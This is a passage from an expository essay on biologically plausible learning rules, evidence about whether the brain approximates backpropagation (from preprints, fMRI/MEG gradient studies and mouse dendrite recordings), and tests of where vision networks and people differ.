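$$\Delta W_1\propto B\,e\,x^T.$$

The feedback connections then don't have to match the strengths of the forward ones. If the random numbers are 1 and 0.5, the hidden weights change in proportion to 1 and 0.5. The change to the second weight has the wrong sign, because more activity in that unit lowers the output. But with steps of one tenth that size, the error still falls from 1 to 0.715, compared with 0.375 under backpropagation. Over many steps the output weights tend to come to roughly agree with $B$, and the random feedback becomes more useful. *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?* (2025) reports that the rule can also run continuously, without separate forward and backward phases. This requires signals to travel much faster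 than connections change, and connections to change much faster than they decay.

Contrastive Hebbian learning compares two states of the network. In the free state the network produces its own output $\hat y$, and in the clamped state the output units are held at the target $y$. Feedback of strength $\gamma$ runs from the output to the hidden layer in both states, so the hidden activity is $h_f=W_1x+\gamma W_2^T\hat y$ when free and $h_c=W_1x+\gamma W_2^Ty$ when clamped. The weights then change by the difference in joint activity:

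$$\Delta W_1\propto\frac{h_cx^T-h_fx^T}{\gamma},\qquad \Delta W_2\propto y\,h_c^T-\hat y\,h_f^T.$$

In the example, with $\gamma=1$, the hidden activities are 0.5 and 1 in the free state and 2.5 and 0 in the clamped state. The hidden weights therefore change by 2 and −1, as under backpropagation, although no neuron carries an error signal. The output weights change by 2.5 and 0, whereas backpropagation would change them by 0.5 and 1. The rule still needs two phases, and its feedback mirrors the forward weights.

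In predictive coding, each layer's activity has a predicted value, and the error $\varepsilon_l$ of layer $l$ is the difference between the two. The activities first settle to reduce the total squared error. Each connection then changes according to the error at its receiving end and the activity at its sending end:

$$F=\sum_l\|\varepsilon_l\|^2,\qquad \Delta W_l\propto\varepsilon_l\,x_{l-1}^T.$$

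Suppose the predictions run from input to output, as in the version that Whittington and Bogacz related to backpropagation. With the output held at 1, both hidden units settle at about 0.83. Their predicted values were 0.5 and 1, so their errors are 0.33 and −0.17. These errors are smaller than backpropagation's 2 and −1 but in the same proportion. Each connection can use them with only local information.

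Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is quite different. It depends on the time $\Delta t$ from a spike in the sending neuron to a spike in the receiving one:

$$\Delta w=\begin{cases}A_+e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \Delta t>0\\-A_-e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \Delta t<0\end{cases}$$

A connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires before the receiving one and weakens if it fires after. With $A_+=A_-=0.003$ and $\tau_+=\tau_-=20$ milliseconds, the weight increases by 0.0018 if the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds earlier and by 0.0004 if it fires 40 milliseconds earlier. Neuroscientists have observed this kind of change in real synapses, which makes STDP the most realistic of these rules in that respect. But the formula contains no target or error, so it doesn't direct learning towards a task.

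None of these rules avoids every objection to backpropagation. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) evaluates nine families of rules, including these, and concludes that no fully plausible rule has yet been found for networks with many layers. It adds that researchers disagree about what "plausible" means.

### A continuous range of rules

Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, took the deep linear network from the canary example and let two numbers set its learning rule. One is the feedback strength $\gamma$ from contrastive Hebbian learning. Multiplying out the formulas for that rule gives

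$$\Delta W_1\propto W_2^T(y-\hat y)x^T,\qquad \Delta W_2\propto(y-\hat y)x^TW_1^T+\gamma(yy^T-\hat y\hat y^T)W_2.$$

When $\gamma$ is close to 0, the last term nearly vanishes and the rule approximates backpropagation. When $\gamma$ is 1, the rule is standard contrastive Hebbian learning. When it is −1, feedback inhibits the hidden layer, much as higher areas in predictive coding cancel the activity they predict. Cao and colleagues call this setting "quasi-predictive coding" because it differs in some details from standard predictive coding.

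The other number, $\eta$, adds plain Hebbian learning to the first layer, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. For a hidden unit with input $x$, activity $h$ and incoming weights $w$, the added change is $\eta h(x-hw)$, where the $-hw$ term stops the weights from growing without limit. This change doesn't depend on the target. A negative $\eta$ weakens connections between neurons that are active together, which is called anti-Hebbian learning.

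The network had to learn 15 properties of eight items: two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. Each item had its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that an oak is more like a pine than like a salmon. Any similarity between the hidden layer's representations of the two trees had to come from the properties. The network had 32 hidden units and started with tiny random weights.

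Many of the rules reached zero training error, so by the usual standard they had learned the task. Cao and colleagues then checked for three features of children's learning. They measured the time between learning one level of the hierarchy and the next to see whether broad distinctions came before fine ones, counted sudden drops in error to detect progress in stages, and added up the network's wrong predictions for one property during training to detect temporary false beliefs.

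Backpropagation showed all three, and so did contrastive Hebbian learning and moderate amounts of the other ingredients. Strong Hebbian learning did not, and quasi-predictive coding learned every level except the finest at about the same time. The formulas suggest why. While the weights are still tiny, they make a pattern with singular value $s$ grow at the rate

$$\frac{s}{2}\left(\gamma s+\sqrt{\gamma^2s^2+4}\right).$$

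These are the rates for the patterns in the earlier table of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose.

| Rule | What all four share | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-predictive coding ($\gamma=-1$) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Backpropagation ($\gamma\to0$) | 2.65 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Contrastive Hebbian ($\gamma=1$) | 7.89 | 3.79 | 1.62 |

The broadest pattern grows 2.65 times as fast as the finest under backpropagation, but only 1.4 times as fast under quasi-predictive coding. Quasi-predictive coding therefore learns the levels at nearly the same time. All three rules use the same data and approach the same answers.

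### Different hidden layers and different guesses

The similarities in the hidden layer also differed, emphasising the split between animals and plants under strongly negative feedback and fine distinctions such as oak against pine under strongly positive feedback. The extra term in the second-layer formula explains this. Positive feedback adds most to the output weights for the broadest patterns, and because the two layers' weights must still multiply to the same result, the hidden layer represents those patterns more weakly.

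Strong Hebbian learning had a larger effect. The network learned quickly, somewhat like a network with a single layer of weights, but the similarities between its hidden representations no longer reflected the hierarchy. Presumably the Hebbian part built up the first layer before the errors could shape it, and the output layer then learned the properties from the resulting representations. Strong anti-Hebbian learning was slow, and its network had separated only the broad categories by the time networks using the other rules had finished learning.

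Cao and colleagues also measured how much the error-driven and Hebbian parts of the rule each contributed to the change in the first layer. The error-driven part contributed substantially in a region centred on backpropagation, which largely overlapped with the region where networks learned broad distinctions first. Under strong Hebbian learning, the network still gave correct answers, but most of the change was unsupervised, so the task did little to reshape the hidden layer.

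To test whether this affects behaviour, they taught the network an unfamiliar property of oaks, as in the earlier example with canaries, and checked which other items it extended the property to. A network trained by backpropagation extended the property to everything early in training, then to fewer items, and finally in line with the hierarchy. With $\gamma=1$ and a slight anti-Hebbian component ($\eta=-0.001$), the network learned opposed activity patterns for close relatives such as oak and pine, and even at the end of training it did not extend the property in line with the hierarchy.

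This is good evidence that the learning rule matters. The networks had the same architecture, data and tiny starting weights, and many gave the same answers, yet they represented the items differently and would generalise differently. Sotala's hypothesis allows for any learning mechanism, but here the rule helped determine which of several equally good solutions the network found.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that Hebbian learning changes the objective as well as the rule. On its own, the Hebbian part finds the strongest pattern in the inputs, whatever the task, so we should expect it to produce a different hidden layer. This is a fair point about the most extreme cases, but it doesn't explain the differences along the feedback axis, where every rule corrected the same errors and reached the same answers. Those differences were milder, however, because the hierarchy was present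 in all the hidden layers, with more weight on one level or another.

The result also gives little support to the idea that a more brain-like rule would produce more human-like concepts. The region that matched children's learning was centred on backpropagation, and the rule furthest from backpropagation, strong Hebbian learning, has the most evidence in real synapses. However, researchers already knew that networks trained by backpropagation showed the three features, so a test that uses only those features may favour similar rules. The test also can't distinguish backpropagation from contrastive Hebbian learning, which passed too.

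Cao and colleagues deliberately chose inputs without any structure, and they say that Hebbian learning might well show the human sequence if the inputs were hierarchical too. Real inputs often are hierarchical. Two trees look more alike than a tree and a fish, so a learner with no access to the properties could still find some of the hierarchy. The network was also linear with a single hidden layer, and nobody compared it with brain recordings.

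### Four rules and three people

Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher in Switzerland, made that comparison in five preprints that apparently have not been peer reviewed. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) used one small network with three convolutional layers and two layers that turn their output into a label. He trained it with backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding or STDP on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. He repeated each condition from five random starting points and kept an untrained baseline.

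He then showed the networks 720 pictures of objects from THINGS and used RSA to compare them with fMRI recordings from three people. The first layer stood for V1, the third for the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an area that responds to objects, and the fourth for IT. Each accuracy below comes from one starting point, and each brain score is an average over all five.

| | Test accuracy | V1 | LOC | IT |
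|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| Lower bound of the noise ceiling | – | 0.051 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

In LOC, backpropagation, predictive coding and STDP all scored above the untrained network, and feedback alignment was borderline. The trained networks did not differ detectably from one another, although their accuracies ranged from 38.8 to 75 per cent. In IT, no two networks differed detectably, trained or untrained.

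The data are too weak to show that the learning rule hardly matters in LOC. The 95 per cent interval for backpropagation's lead over feedback alignment runs from −0.001 to 0.010, and backpropagation's own score is 0.008. The recordings are therefore compatible with no difference and with a difference as large as that score. One of the three people also gave a consistently weak signal.

Leutenegger (2026) reports in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* that training under predictive coding changed the first layer's weights by only 2.1 per cent of their starting size, compared with 29.4 per cent under backpropagation. It did not change the weights of the third layer, the one he compared with LOC, at all. Learning in that layer therefore cannot explain why predictive coding scored higher there than the untrained network. The higher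 score may have come from the small changes in earlier layers, the normalisation settings that accumulate during training, or the settling process that produces this network's activities.

Backpropagation also trained the last two layers of the predictive coding and STDP networks, because neither rule can learn labels on its own. The comparison with IT used one of those layers, so it is very weak evidence about either rule. The accuracies are hard to interpret for the same reason. If predictive coding barely changed the filters, its 56.7 per cent accuracy probably came mostly from the layers that backpropagation trained, and STDP's accuracy was only slightly higher. A fair baseline would have random filters and a trained readout, but the untrained network in the table has a random readout too.

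Feedback alignment did train throughout, but its first-layer weights started about 2.4 times as large, and it used a different method for choosing step sizes. The cleanest comparison in the study is therefore between backpropagation and no training. The study is a much less direct test of the four rules than the table makes it appear.

### The corrections in early visual cortex

The results for V1 attracted more attention in the preprints because they seemed to favour brain-like learning. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, Leutenegger (2026) found that after one pass through the pictures, the networks' match with V1 had fallen by 90 per cent under backpropagation, but only by 25 per cent under predictive coding and 31 per cent under STDP. He proposed that sending an error signal through the whole network damages early visual representations, while local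 rules preserve them.

In August 2026 he withdrew that conclusion because of a fault in the software for batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each unit's activity by its average and spread. During training, the network computes these from the current batch of pictures, and afterwards it should switch to stored values. The code for predictive coding and STDP never made this switch, so those two networks kept readjusting to the test pictures, which cancelled the drift in activity that the study was meant to measure.

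After the fault was repaired, the V1 score fell by 0.040 over training with predictive coding, instead of rising by 0.001, and fell by 0.018 with STDP, instead of rising by 0.004. With backpropagation it fell by 0.031. Predictive coding now seemed to lower the score more than backpropagation did, which reversed the main finding. But the predictive coding network's filters hardly changed during training, so its learning rule is unlikely to have caused such a large drop. Leutenegger suspects the stored normalisation values.

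The same fault affected *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026), which compared the same rules with recordings from macaques. A repeat from a single starting point reproduced one of its findings for STDP but not for predictive coding, and changed the ranking of the rules in V4 and IT.

After the repair, the untrained network still matched V1 better than any trained one, but its lead depended on picture size. The networks had trained on pictures 32 pixels wide, while the comparison with the brain used pictures 224 pixels wide. At 32 pixels, the untrained network scored 0.001 lower than the network trained with backpropagation. As the pictures got larger, the difference shifted steadily in the untrained network's favor, and at 224 pixels it led by 0.030.

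Two larger networks that had trained at 224 pixels also matched V1 better at low resolution, so a mismatch between training and testing is unlikely to be the cause. Leutenegger then shrank the pictures to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, so that they contained no extra detail. The lead was still +0.035, so it came from the size of the input rather than the added detail. He could not find the mechanism, but he found that the average brightness of each picture, a single number, matched V1 with a score of 0.054, about as well as the best network. The test is therefore not much use for ranking learning rules.

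### A shared response in every pattern

The lead probably came from how Leutenegger had normalised the activity before computing correlations, according to his later preprint, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026). Some voxels respond more than others whatever the picture, and this shared profile can dominate the comparison.

Suppose one picture changes the activity of three voxels by 1, −2 and 1, and another changes it by −1, 2 and −1. The patterns are opposites, so their correlation is −1 and their dissimilarity (one minus the correlation) is 2. If the voxels also respond to every picture with 3, 0 and −3, the patterns become (4, −2, −2) and (2, 2, −4). These correlate at 0.5, so their dissimilarity falls to 0.5. If the shared response were twice as strong, the dissimilarity would be about 0.15. A dissimilarity table built from patterns like these mostly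 records how strongly the voxels respond to each picture.

Networks have shared profiles too, and the untrained network's table depended on overall response strength more than the trained network's did. Because the brain table had the same problem, this inflated the untrained network's match score more than the trained network's. When Leutenegger removed the shared profile from the brain recordings, the untrained network's lead shrank from 0.030 to 0.005. When he instead put the network's units on a common scale, the network trained with backpropagation led by 0.011, and picture size no longer made much difference. So the earlier claim that training damages the match with V1 isn't supported either.

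He also ran the analysis in 28 ways. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 and clearly behind in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive. He then used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has fMRI recordings from eight people. With that dataset's standard normalisation, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. He predicted that its lead would return in the recordings without normalisation, and recorded the prediction before downloading them. The lead appeared in all eight people, at +0.116 on average. This result is much stronger evidence than another analysis of the original data would have been.

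He cannot explain why the untrained network was still ahead in the THINGS recordings when he used straight-line distance, which a shared profile cannot affect. He reports that 24 of his 88 advance predictions failed. He also discloses that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote analysis code and drafted most of the text.

In LOC, the network trained with backpropagation still had an advantage over the untrained network after the change of scale (+0.007), and a similar advantage appeared in all eight people in the second dataset. The LOC comparison between networks trained with different learning rules was not repeated.

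An encoding model gave a different result for V1. It estimates each voxel's average response separately, so a shared profile cannot distort its score. In the THINGS data, backpropagation predicted V1 better than feedback alignment, predictive coding, STDP and the untrained network. Backpropagation ranked first from all five starting points and at every level of spatial detail. With the image divided into a four-by-four grid, its median correlation with the recordings was 0.086. In the second dataset, it also beat the untrained network in all eight people.

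This result appears to reverse the original claim, because backpropagation, the least realistic rule, gave the best match with the brain. But backpropagation was also the only rule that trained the whole network well, and predictive coding barely changed its filters from their starting values. Backpropagation's lead may only show that a well-trained network predicts V1 better than a poorly trained one. Even the well-trained network did worse than a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast, which scored 0.106 on the same grid.

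## Whether the brain learns by anything like backpropagation

The experiments with swapped learning rules use backpropagation as the unrealistic option. If the brain learns by something close to backpropagation, networks and people would have similar concepts partly because they learn in similar ways. The similar concepts would then be much weaker support for Sotala's claim that very different mechanisms can produce the same concepts.

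### What counts as similar

*Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* points out that successful learning must, by definition, have changed the brain in a direction that reduces error. If the changes are small, they must point at least partly in the direction that backpropagation would choose, whatever learning rule produced them.

In the small network from the first section, even random feedback changed the hidden weights in a direction whose cosine with backpropagation's was 0.6, although one of the two changes had the wrong sign. Evidence that the brain learns by something like backpropagation therefore has to show more than a helpful change in an animal's neurons. It has to show whether each neuron receives its own error signal, and whether the brain computes that signal by passing errors down from higher areas to lower ones.

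### Feedback that changes activity

In 2020, Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and three co-authors proposed a way for the cortex to approximate backpropagation. The cortex has plenty of feedback connections, but it is hard to see how they could deliver the exact errors the algorithm requires. In their proposal, feedback instead changes the activity of neurons in lower areas, and this change serves as the error.

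Contrastive Hebbian learning is a simple example. In the small network, the difference in hidden activity between the free and clamped states equalled the error that backpropagation computes. A synapse can use such a difference without information from elsewhere in the network, because the difference is in its own neuron's activity.

The neuron needs a way to compare its activity with and without the feedback. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* describes an early idea for making this comparison over time. The network first makes a prediction, then the outcome arrives and its effects spread through two-way connections. Each synapse changes according to how the activity is changing at that moment.

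The same paper gives a general reason to take such proposals seriously. Backpropagation is the most capable learning method known for artificial networks, so it is the best available hypothesis about how the cortex should learn. This argument assumes that the brain needs to be good at the same things as an artificial network, which is doubtful.

### Activity that settles before connections change

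In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) reject the argument from capability. They note that backpropagation needs many more exposures than the brain does, and that in networks trained with it, new learning tends to destroy earlier learning. They propose that the brain instead uses "prospective configuration", in which neurons first settle into the activity that would produce the right output, and the connections then change to make that activity permanent. In backpropagation, the connections change first, and the activity changes as a result.

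Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but go on expecting the smell.

Suppose one hidden neuron links the sight of the river to the expected sound and the expected smell, and every weight is 1. Backpropagation weakens the connection from the hidden neuron to the sound. It also weakens the connection from the river to the hidden neuron, which the smell depends on too.

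In a predictive coding network, the hidden activity $h$ first settles to minimise the total squared error:

$$(h-1)^2+(0-h)^2+(1-h)^2.$$

The terms are the errors at the hidden neuron, the sound and the smell. The minimum is at $h=2/3$, where the smell has an error of +1/3 because the lower hidden activity predicts too little of it. The network therefore strengthens the connection to the smell and weakens the other two. The table shows the bear's expectations after one update, with step sizes (0.1 and 0.25) that reduce the expected sound by about the same amount.

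| | Sound of water | Smell of salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation before learning | 1 | 1 |
| What the bear observed | 0 | 1 |
| Expectation after backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Expectation after prospective configuration | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Song and colleagues measure this kind of interference by the cosine of the angle between the change in output and the direction of the target. In this example, the cosine is 0.88 for backpropagation and 0.99 for prospective configuration. In their simulations, the cosine fell as networks trained by backpropagation got deeper, but it stayed much higher under prospective configuration.

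The earlier example of predictive coding gave errors in the same proportions as backpropagation because it had only one output. With two outputs, settling can change which connections the error is attributed to.

Song and colleagues also compared the two rules on standard machine learning tasks, using the best step size for each. Prospective configuration learned faster in a 15-layer image classifier, forgot less when two tasks alternated, and adapted better when the meaning of the outputs kept changing. Its advantage was greatest when the network updated its weights after every example, as an animal must, and shrank when updates were averaged over a batch of examples, as is usual with backpropagation. The tasks were small by the standards of current AI, and letting the network's activity settle takes a lot of computation on ordinary hardware.

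### Learning about a context that was not there

The more relevant evidence comes from people. In one experiment that Song and colleagues modelled, participants moved a stick towards a target while something pushed it off course, one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, some trials combined the red background with the push that had gone with blue. After such a trial, participants compensated differently on blue backgrounds, even though the trial had shown a red one.

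Backpropagation does not easily explain this result, because it changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the sending neuron. A hidden neuron that represents the blue context is silent when the background is red. Under prospective configuration, the familiar push partly reactivates that neuron before any connection changes, so the network can learn about the blue context. Song and colleagues reproduced the behaviour with prospective configuration in a minimal network and in larger, fully connected ones, but could not reproduce it with backpropagation.

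In another experiment, people chose between two options, one more likely to pay off than the other, and the odds occasionally swapped. When a choice went unrewarded and the person switched, a signal of expected reward in the medial prefrontal cortex rose, apparently because the failure of one option had raised the value of the other. Prospective configuration again reproduced this pattern, but backpropagation did not.

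These results favour a process that infers the hidden context before learning about it. They are weaker evidence for a particular rule at the synapses, because choices and fMRI signals do not show when individual connections changed. More abstract statistical models had already accounted for the same data. A network with feedback that was trained by backpropagation might also infer the context through its ordinary activity.

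The two accounts are also closer than they appear. Song and colleagues explain that predictive coding networks approximate backpropagation if the target pulls on the output only very weakly, or if the weights change before the activity settles. Max and colleagues propose a cortical model in which the strength of this pull can be adjusted. A weak pull gives learning like backpropagation, and a strong one gives learning in which the activity moves towards a target. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how strongly feedback drives neurons in the cortex, which researchers can measure.

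### Searching for gradients in brain recordings

If the brain passes errors backwards as patterns of activity, those patterns might show up in recordings. Raugel and colleagues looked for them in 2026. Most earlier comparisons had used only the forward activity of a network. This one also used its gradients, the error signals that backpropagation computes at each layer, and tested three predictions:

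1. A linear map from the gradients should predict the brain's responses to the same pictures.
2. The match with gradients should peak later than the match with forward activity.
3. Forward activity should match the brain in ascending order, from early visual areas to higher ones, and the gradients should then follow in descending order.

The main network was a small version of DINOv3. For each picture, the researchers computed the mismatch between its student and teacher networks and passed the error back through 12 layers. They compressed the resulting signals from about four million dimensions to 300 before fitting an encoding model. They repeated the comparison with the seven other networks: three image classifiers (ViT-L/16, ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-50), three models trained on pictures and text (OWL-ViT, CLIP and SigLIP2) and ViT-MAE.

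As in the group's 2025 study of DINOv3, the fMRI data came from eight people and the MEG data from four.

The first prediction held for all eight networks. Gradients also predicted some brain activity that forward activity did not. For a fair comparison, the researchers tested 300 numbers describing forward activity against a mixture of 150 forward numbers and 150 gradient numbers. The mixture predicted brain activity better, mainly in the later visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the picture appeared.

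However, the gradients matched brain regions in the wrong order. For forward activity, regions further from V1 matched deeper layers, with a correlation of 0.35 across the best-predicted third of regions. If each region received the errors for its own stage of processing, the correlation for gradients should also be positive. It was −0.27, so regions near V1 tended to match the gradients of deep layers.

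The timing did not fit backpropagation either. The forward layers peaked in order from shallow to deep, but the gradients of all layers peaked at the same time as the last forward layer. Backpropagation should have produced a second sequence, starting after the first and running from deep to shallow. The same spatial and temporal patterns appeared when the researchers combined all eight networks.

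### How much the missing sequence rules out

Raugel and colleagues think the brain probably learns differently, but they accept that their findings do not contradict the theoretical possibility of backpropagation there. The results count against the more specific possibility that the brain responds to photographs by computing errors like DINOv3's and sending them down from area to area in signals strong and slow enough for a scanner to detect.

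The evidence for a reversed order is weak. A correlation of −0.27 means a region's distance from V1 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in which layer matched it best, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). It is safer to conclude that the predicted order was absent than that the brain reverses it.

The participants were also not learning anything in particular. The MEG participants looked at pictures, while the fMRI participants had to recognise ones they had seen before. Neither group received corrections about what the pictures showed. An adult may have little left to learn from an ordinary photograph, so any error signal may be small. Similarly, the extra brain activity that DINOv3's gradients explained peaked after 10,000 training steps and then declined, which the researchers suggest happened because the student and teacher networks were coming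 to agree.

Even a brain that ran exact backpropagation would produce different gradients from DINOv3's if it had a different objective, and nobody knows whether the brain's objective is similar. For the three image classifiers, the researchers computed errors from how well the picture matched a caption, although those networks had learned from labels.

The successful prediction has a similar weakness. A gradient depends on the picture as well as the error, so it carries information about what the person is seeing, and this information may be in a form that a linear map cannot recover from the network's forward activity. Gradients could therefore predict brain activity that forward activity does not, even if the brain computed no errors.

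Some of the timing evidence fits backpropagation, because the activity that only gradients explained came late, as a backward pass would. But half a second is long enough for memory and attention to play a part, and the pictures shown during MEG disappeared after 1.5 seconds, which would itself cause a response. The researchers also reduced the MEG signal to 30 samples a second, so they could have missed a sequence in which the layers were only a few milliseconds apart. Neither method can distinguish individual synapses or the separate layers of the cortex.

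Finally, the predictions assume a distinct backward stream that follows the forward one, whereas the circuit of Max and colleagues has no separate phases. In a network that settles as a whole, signals related to error could plausibly peak together. Researchers would need to derive separate predictions from these alternatives before testing them with the same recordings.

### Teaching signals in single neurons

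Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, looked for error signals inside individual neurons of mice. They used a task in which they knew what each neuron should do. In ordinary learning, experimenters don't know this, so they can't tell whether a signal pushes a neuron in the right direction.

The researchers chose eight or ten neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex and divided them at random into two groups. Software turned the neurons' activity into the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group rotated the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other rotated it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got sugar water. All six mice improved over two weeks, mainly by reducing activity in the neurons that rotated the pattern away from the target.

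The researchers recorded from each neuron's cell body and its apical dendrites, long branches that reach towards the surface of the cortex. Forward input mostly arrives near the cell body, while feedback arrives on the apical dendrites. According to several theories, this separation lets a neuron receive errors without mixing them with its ordinary input. The activity of the two parts is closely linked, so the researchers used the cell body's signal to predict the dendrite's, then measured whether the dendrite was more or less active than predicted.

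The two groups of neurons responded in opposite ways, whereas a single signal of success broadcast to every neuron should have made them respond alike. When the error was shrinking, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were relatively more active and those of the unhelpful neurons relatively less. When it was growing, the pattern reversed. This happened in all six mice, and it held when the researchers considered only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions.

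They then used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress the apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice did not learn properly. The study was published in *Nature* in February 2026. In the McGovern Institute's accompanying statement, *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Mark Harnett, who led the work, calls it the first biological evidence for this kind of neuron-specific teaching in the cortex.

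This is better evidence for individual error signals than the scanner studies could provide, but it does not establish backpropagation. The dendrites tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, while standard backpropagation uses the error itself. The source of the dendrites' signals is also unknown. Francioni and colleagues say their data could also fit target propagation, in which neurons receive a desired activity instead of an error. Song and colleagues show that target propagation is closely related to prospective configuration.

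The signals may also do more than drive learning. *Apical amplification*, a review of what these dendrites do, argues that backpropagation uses feedback only for learning, whereas the cortex uses context mainly to strengthen relevant signals as it processes them. Suppressing the dendrites could therefore have impaired the mice's control of the pattern as well as their learning. Francioni and colleagues agree that they have not yet separated the two roles.

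The task also did not test the hardest part of credit assignment, because the software connected the chosen neurons directly to the pattern on the screen. This makes them more like a network's output units than its hidden units, and only hidden units need a backward pass. The mice could therefore have learned the task without one. It is still unknown whether the cortex sends errors from one layer to the next or computes them separately in each layer.

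## Tests designed to find where networks and people differ

If the brain and a network learn differently, they may rely on different visual features. Ordinary photographs make such differences hard to find, because an object's shape, texture and background usually all suggest the same answer. Researchers have therefore made pictures in which these clues conflict. They have also tested whether networks show the same perceptual effects as people.

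### Illusions as tests

If someone turns the eyes and mouth of a photographed face upside down, the face looks grotesque, but if the whole picture is then turned upside down, it looks almost normal. Psychologists call this the Thatcher effect. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, restated this and many other known effects as claims about distances, which they could check in any layer of a network. The Thatcher effect implies that the normal and altered faces are further apart when upright ($d_u$) than when inverted ($d_i$), which makes this index positive:

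$$\frac{d_u-d_i}{d_u+d_i}.$$

Distances of 3 and 2 give an index of 0.2. A system that only compared pixels would score zero.

VGG-16, the image classifier in Mahner and colleagues' study, did not show the effect with random weights. After training on objects, it showed the effect in some middle layers and a slight reversal in the last two. A version trained on faces showed the effect increasingly strongly towards the later layers. Both trained versions had the same architecture and learned through backpropagation, so in this case their results differed because of the data and the task.

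The object-trained network also represented left–right mirror images as more alike than upside-down ones, as the monkey brain does. But when an object appeared in the wrong setting, such as a hatchet in a supermarket, the network's accuracy fell by 20 to 27 per cent, compared with 13 to 14 per cent for people.

The trained network did not process three-dimensional shape as people do, allow for one object hiding part of another, or divide objects into their natural parts. It also lacked the global advantage, people's greater sensitivity to overall form than to detail. The untrained network did show this advantage, so training had removed a human-like effect.

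Jacob and colleagues found similar results in several other architectures. But these were all feedforward networks trained to classify objects, so the study can't show whether the missing effects come from backpropagation, the lack of feedback connections or an objective that rewards only correct labels.

One of their results shows that untrained baselines can mislead. A neuron in monkey IT typically responds to two objects with the average of its responses to each. The untrained network followed this rule perfectly, but only because it responded almost identically to every picture (the activity patterns for any two pictures correlated at about 0.98). A similar shared response had distorted Leutenegger's comparisons with V1.

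### Shape against texture

Early evidence suggested that networks recognise objects by shape, much as people do. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested three image classifiers on drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks named about 80 to 90 per cent of the coloured drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15 per cent for greyscale versions and by a further 30 per cent for silhouettes, but it remained far above chance. People also found silhouettes considerably harder.

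Kubilius and colleagues then used nine invented shapes that differed in outline (tall, square or wide) and in style (spiky, smooth or cubic). People mostly grouped them by style, even though shapes with the same outline shared more pixels. The networks' upper layers grouped them by style too.

In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the figure was about 22 per cent.

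The two studies are compatible, because Kubilius and colleagues removed texture, while Geirhos and colleagues made texture and shape conflict. A network can represent shape well and still give texture more weight, just as the network that grouped the lemon with the taxi gave too much weight to colour.

Geirhos and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on photographs redone in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The retrained network chose shape over texture about 81 per cent of the time. They kept the same architecture and learning rule, so the texture bias depended heavily on the training pictures. But in Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's study, similar training did not improve the match with the brain.

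At least one system lacked the texture bias by 2023, when Jaini, Clark and Geirhos turned Imagen, Google's picture generator, into a classifier. It chose shape over texture 99 per cent of the time. Imagen had learned to remove noise from captioned pictures, so its objective and data differed from ResNet-50's. But it also learned through backpropagation, so backpropagation evidently doesn't make a texture bias inevitable. The 2019 figure is therefore a poor guide to vision models in general.

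### Making the same mistakes

Two systems can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. To compare their errors, researchers must allow for the agreement they would expect by chance. If a person and a network each name 80 per cent of pictures correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they will agree on 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $c$ exceeds this expected agreement $c_0$:

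$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}.$$

If a network and a person actually agree on 76 per cent of the pictures, when chance alone would give 68 per cent, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Kappa would be 1 if they always failed on the same pictures.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues applied this measure to people and a wide range of networks, using pictures with changes such as added noise or reduced contrast. The best networks had become more accurate than people on most sets of pictures, but still made different mistakes from people. Networks trained with and without labels agreed with each other much more than with people.

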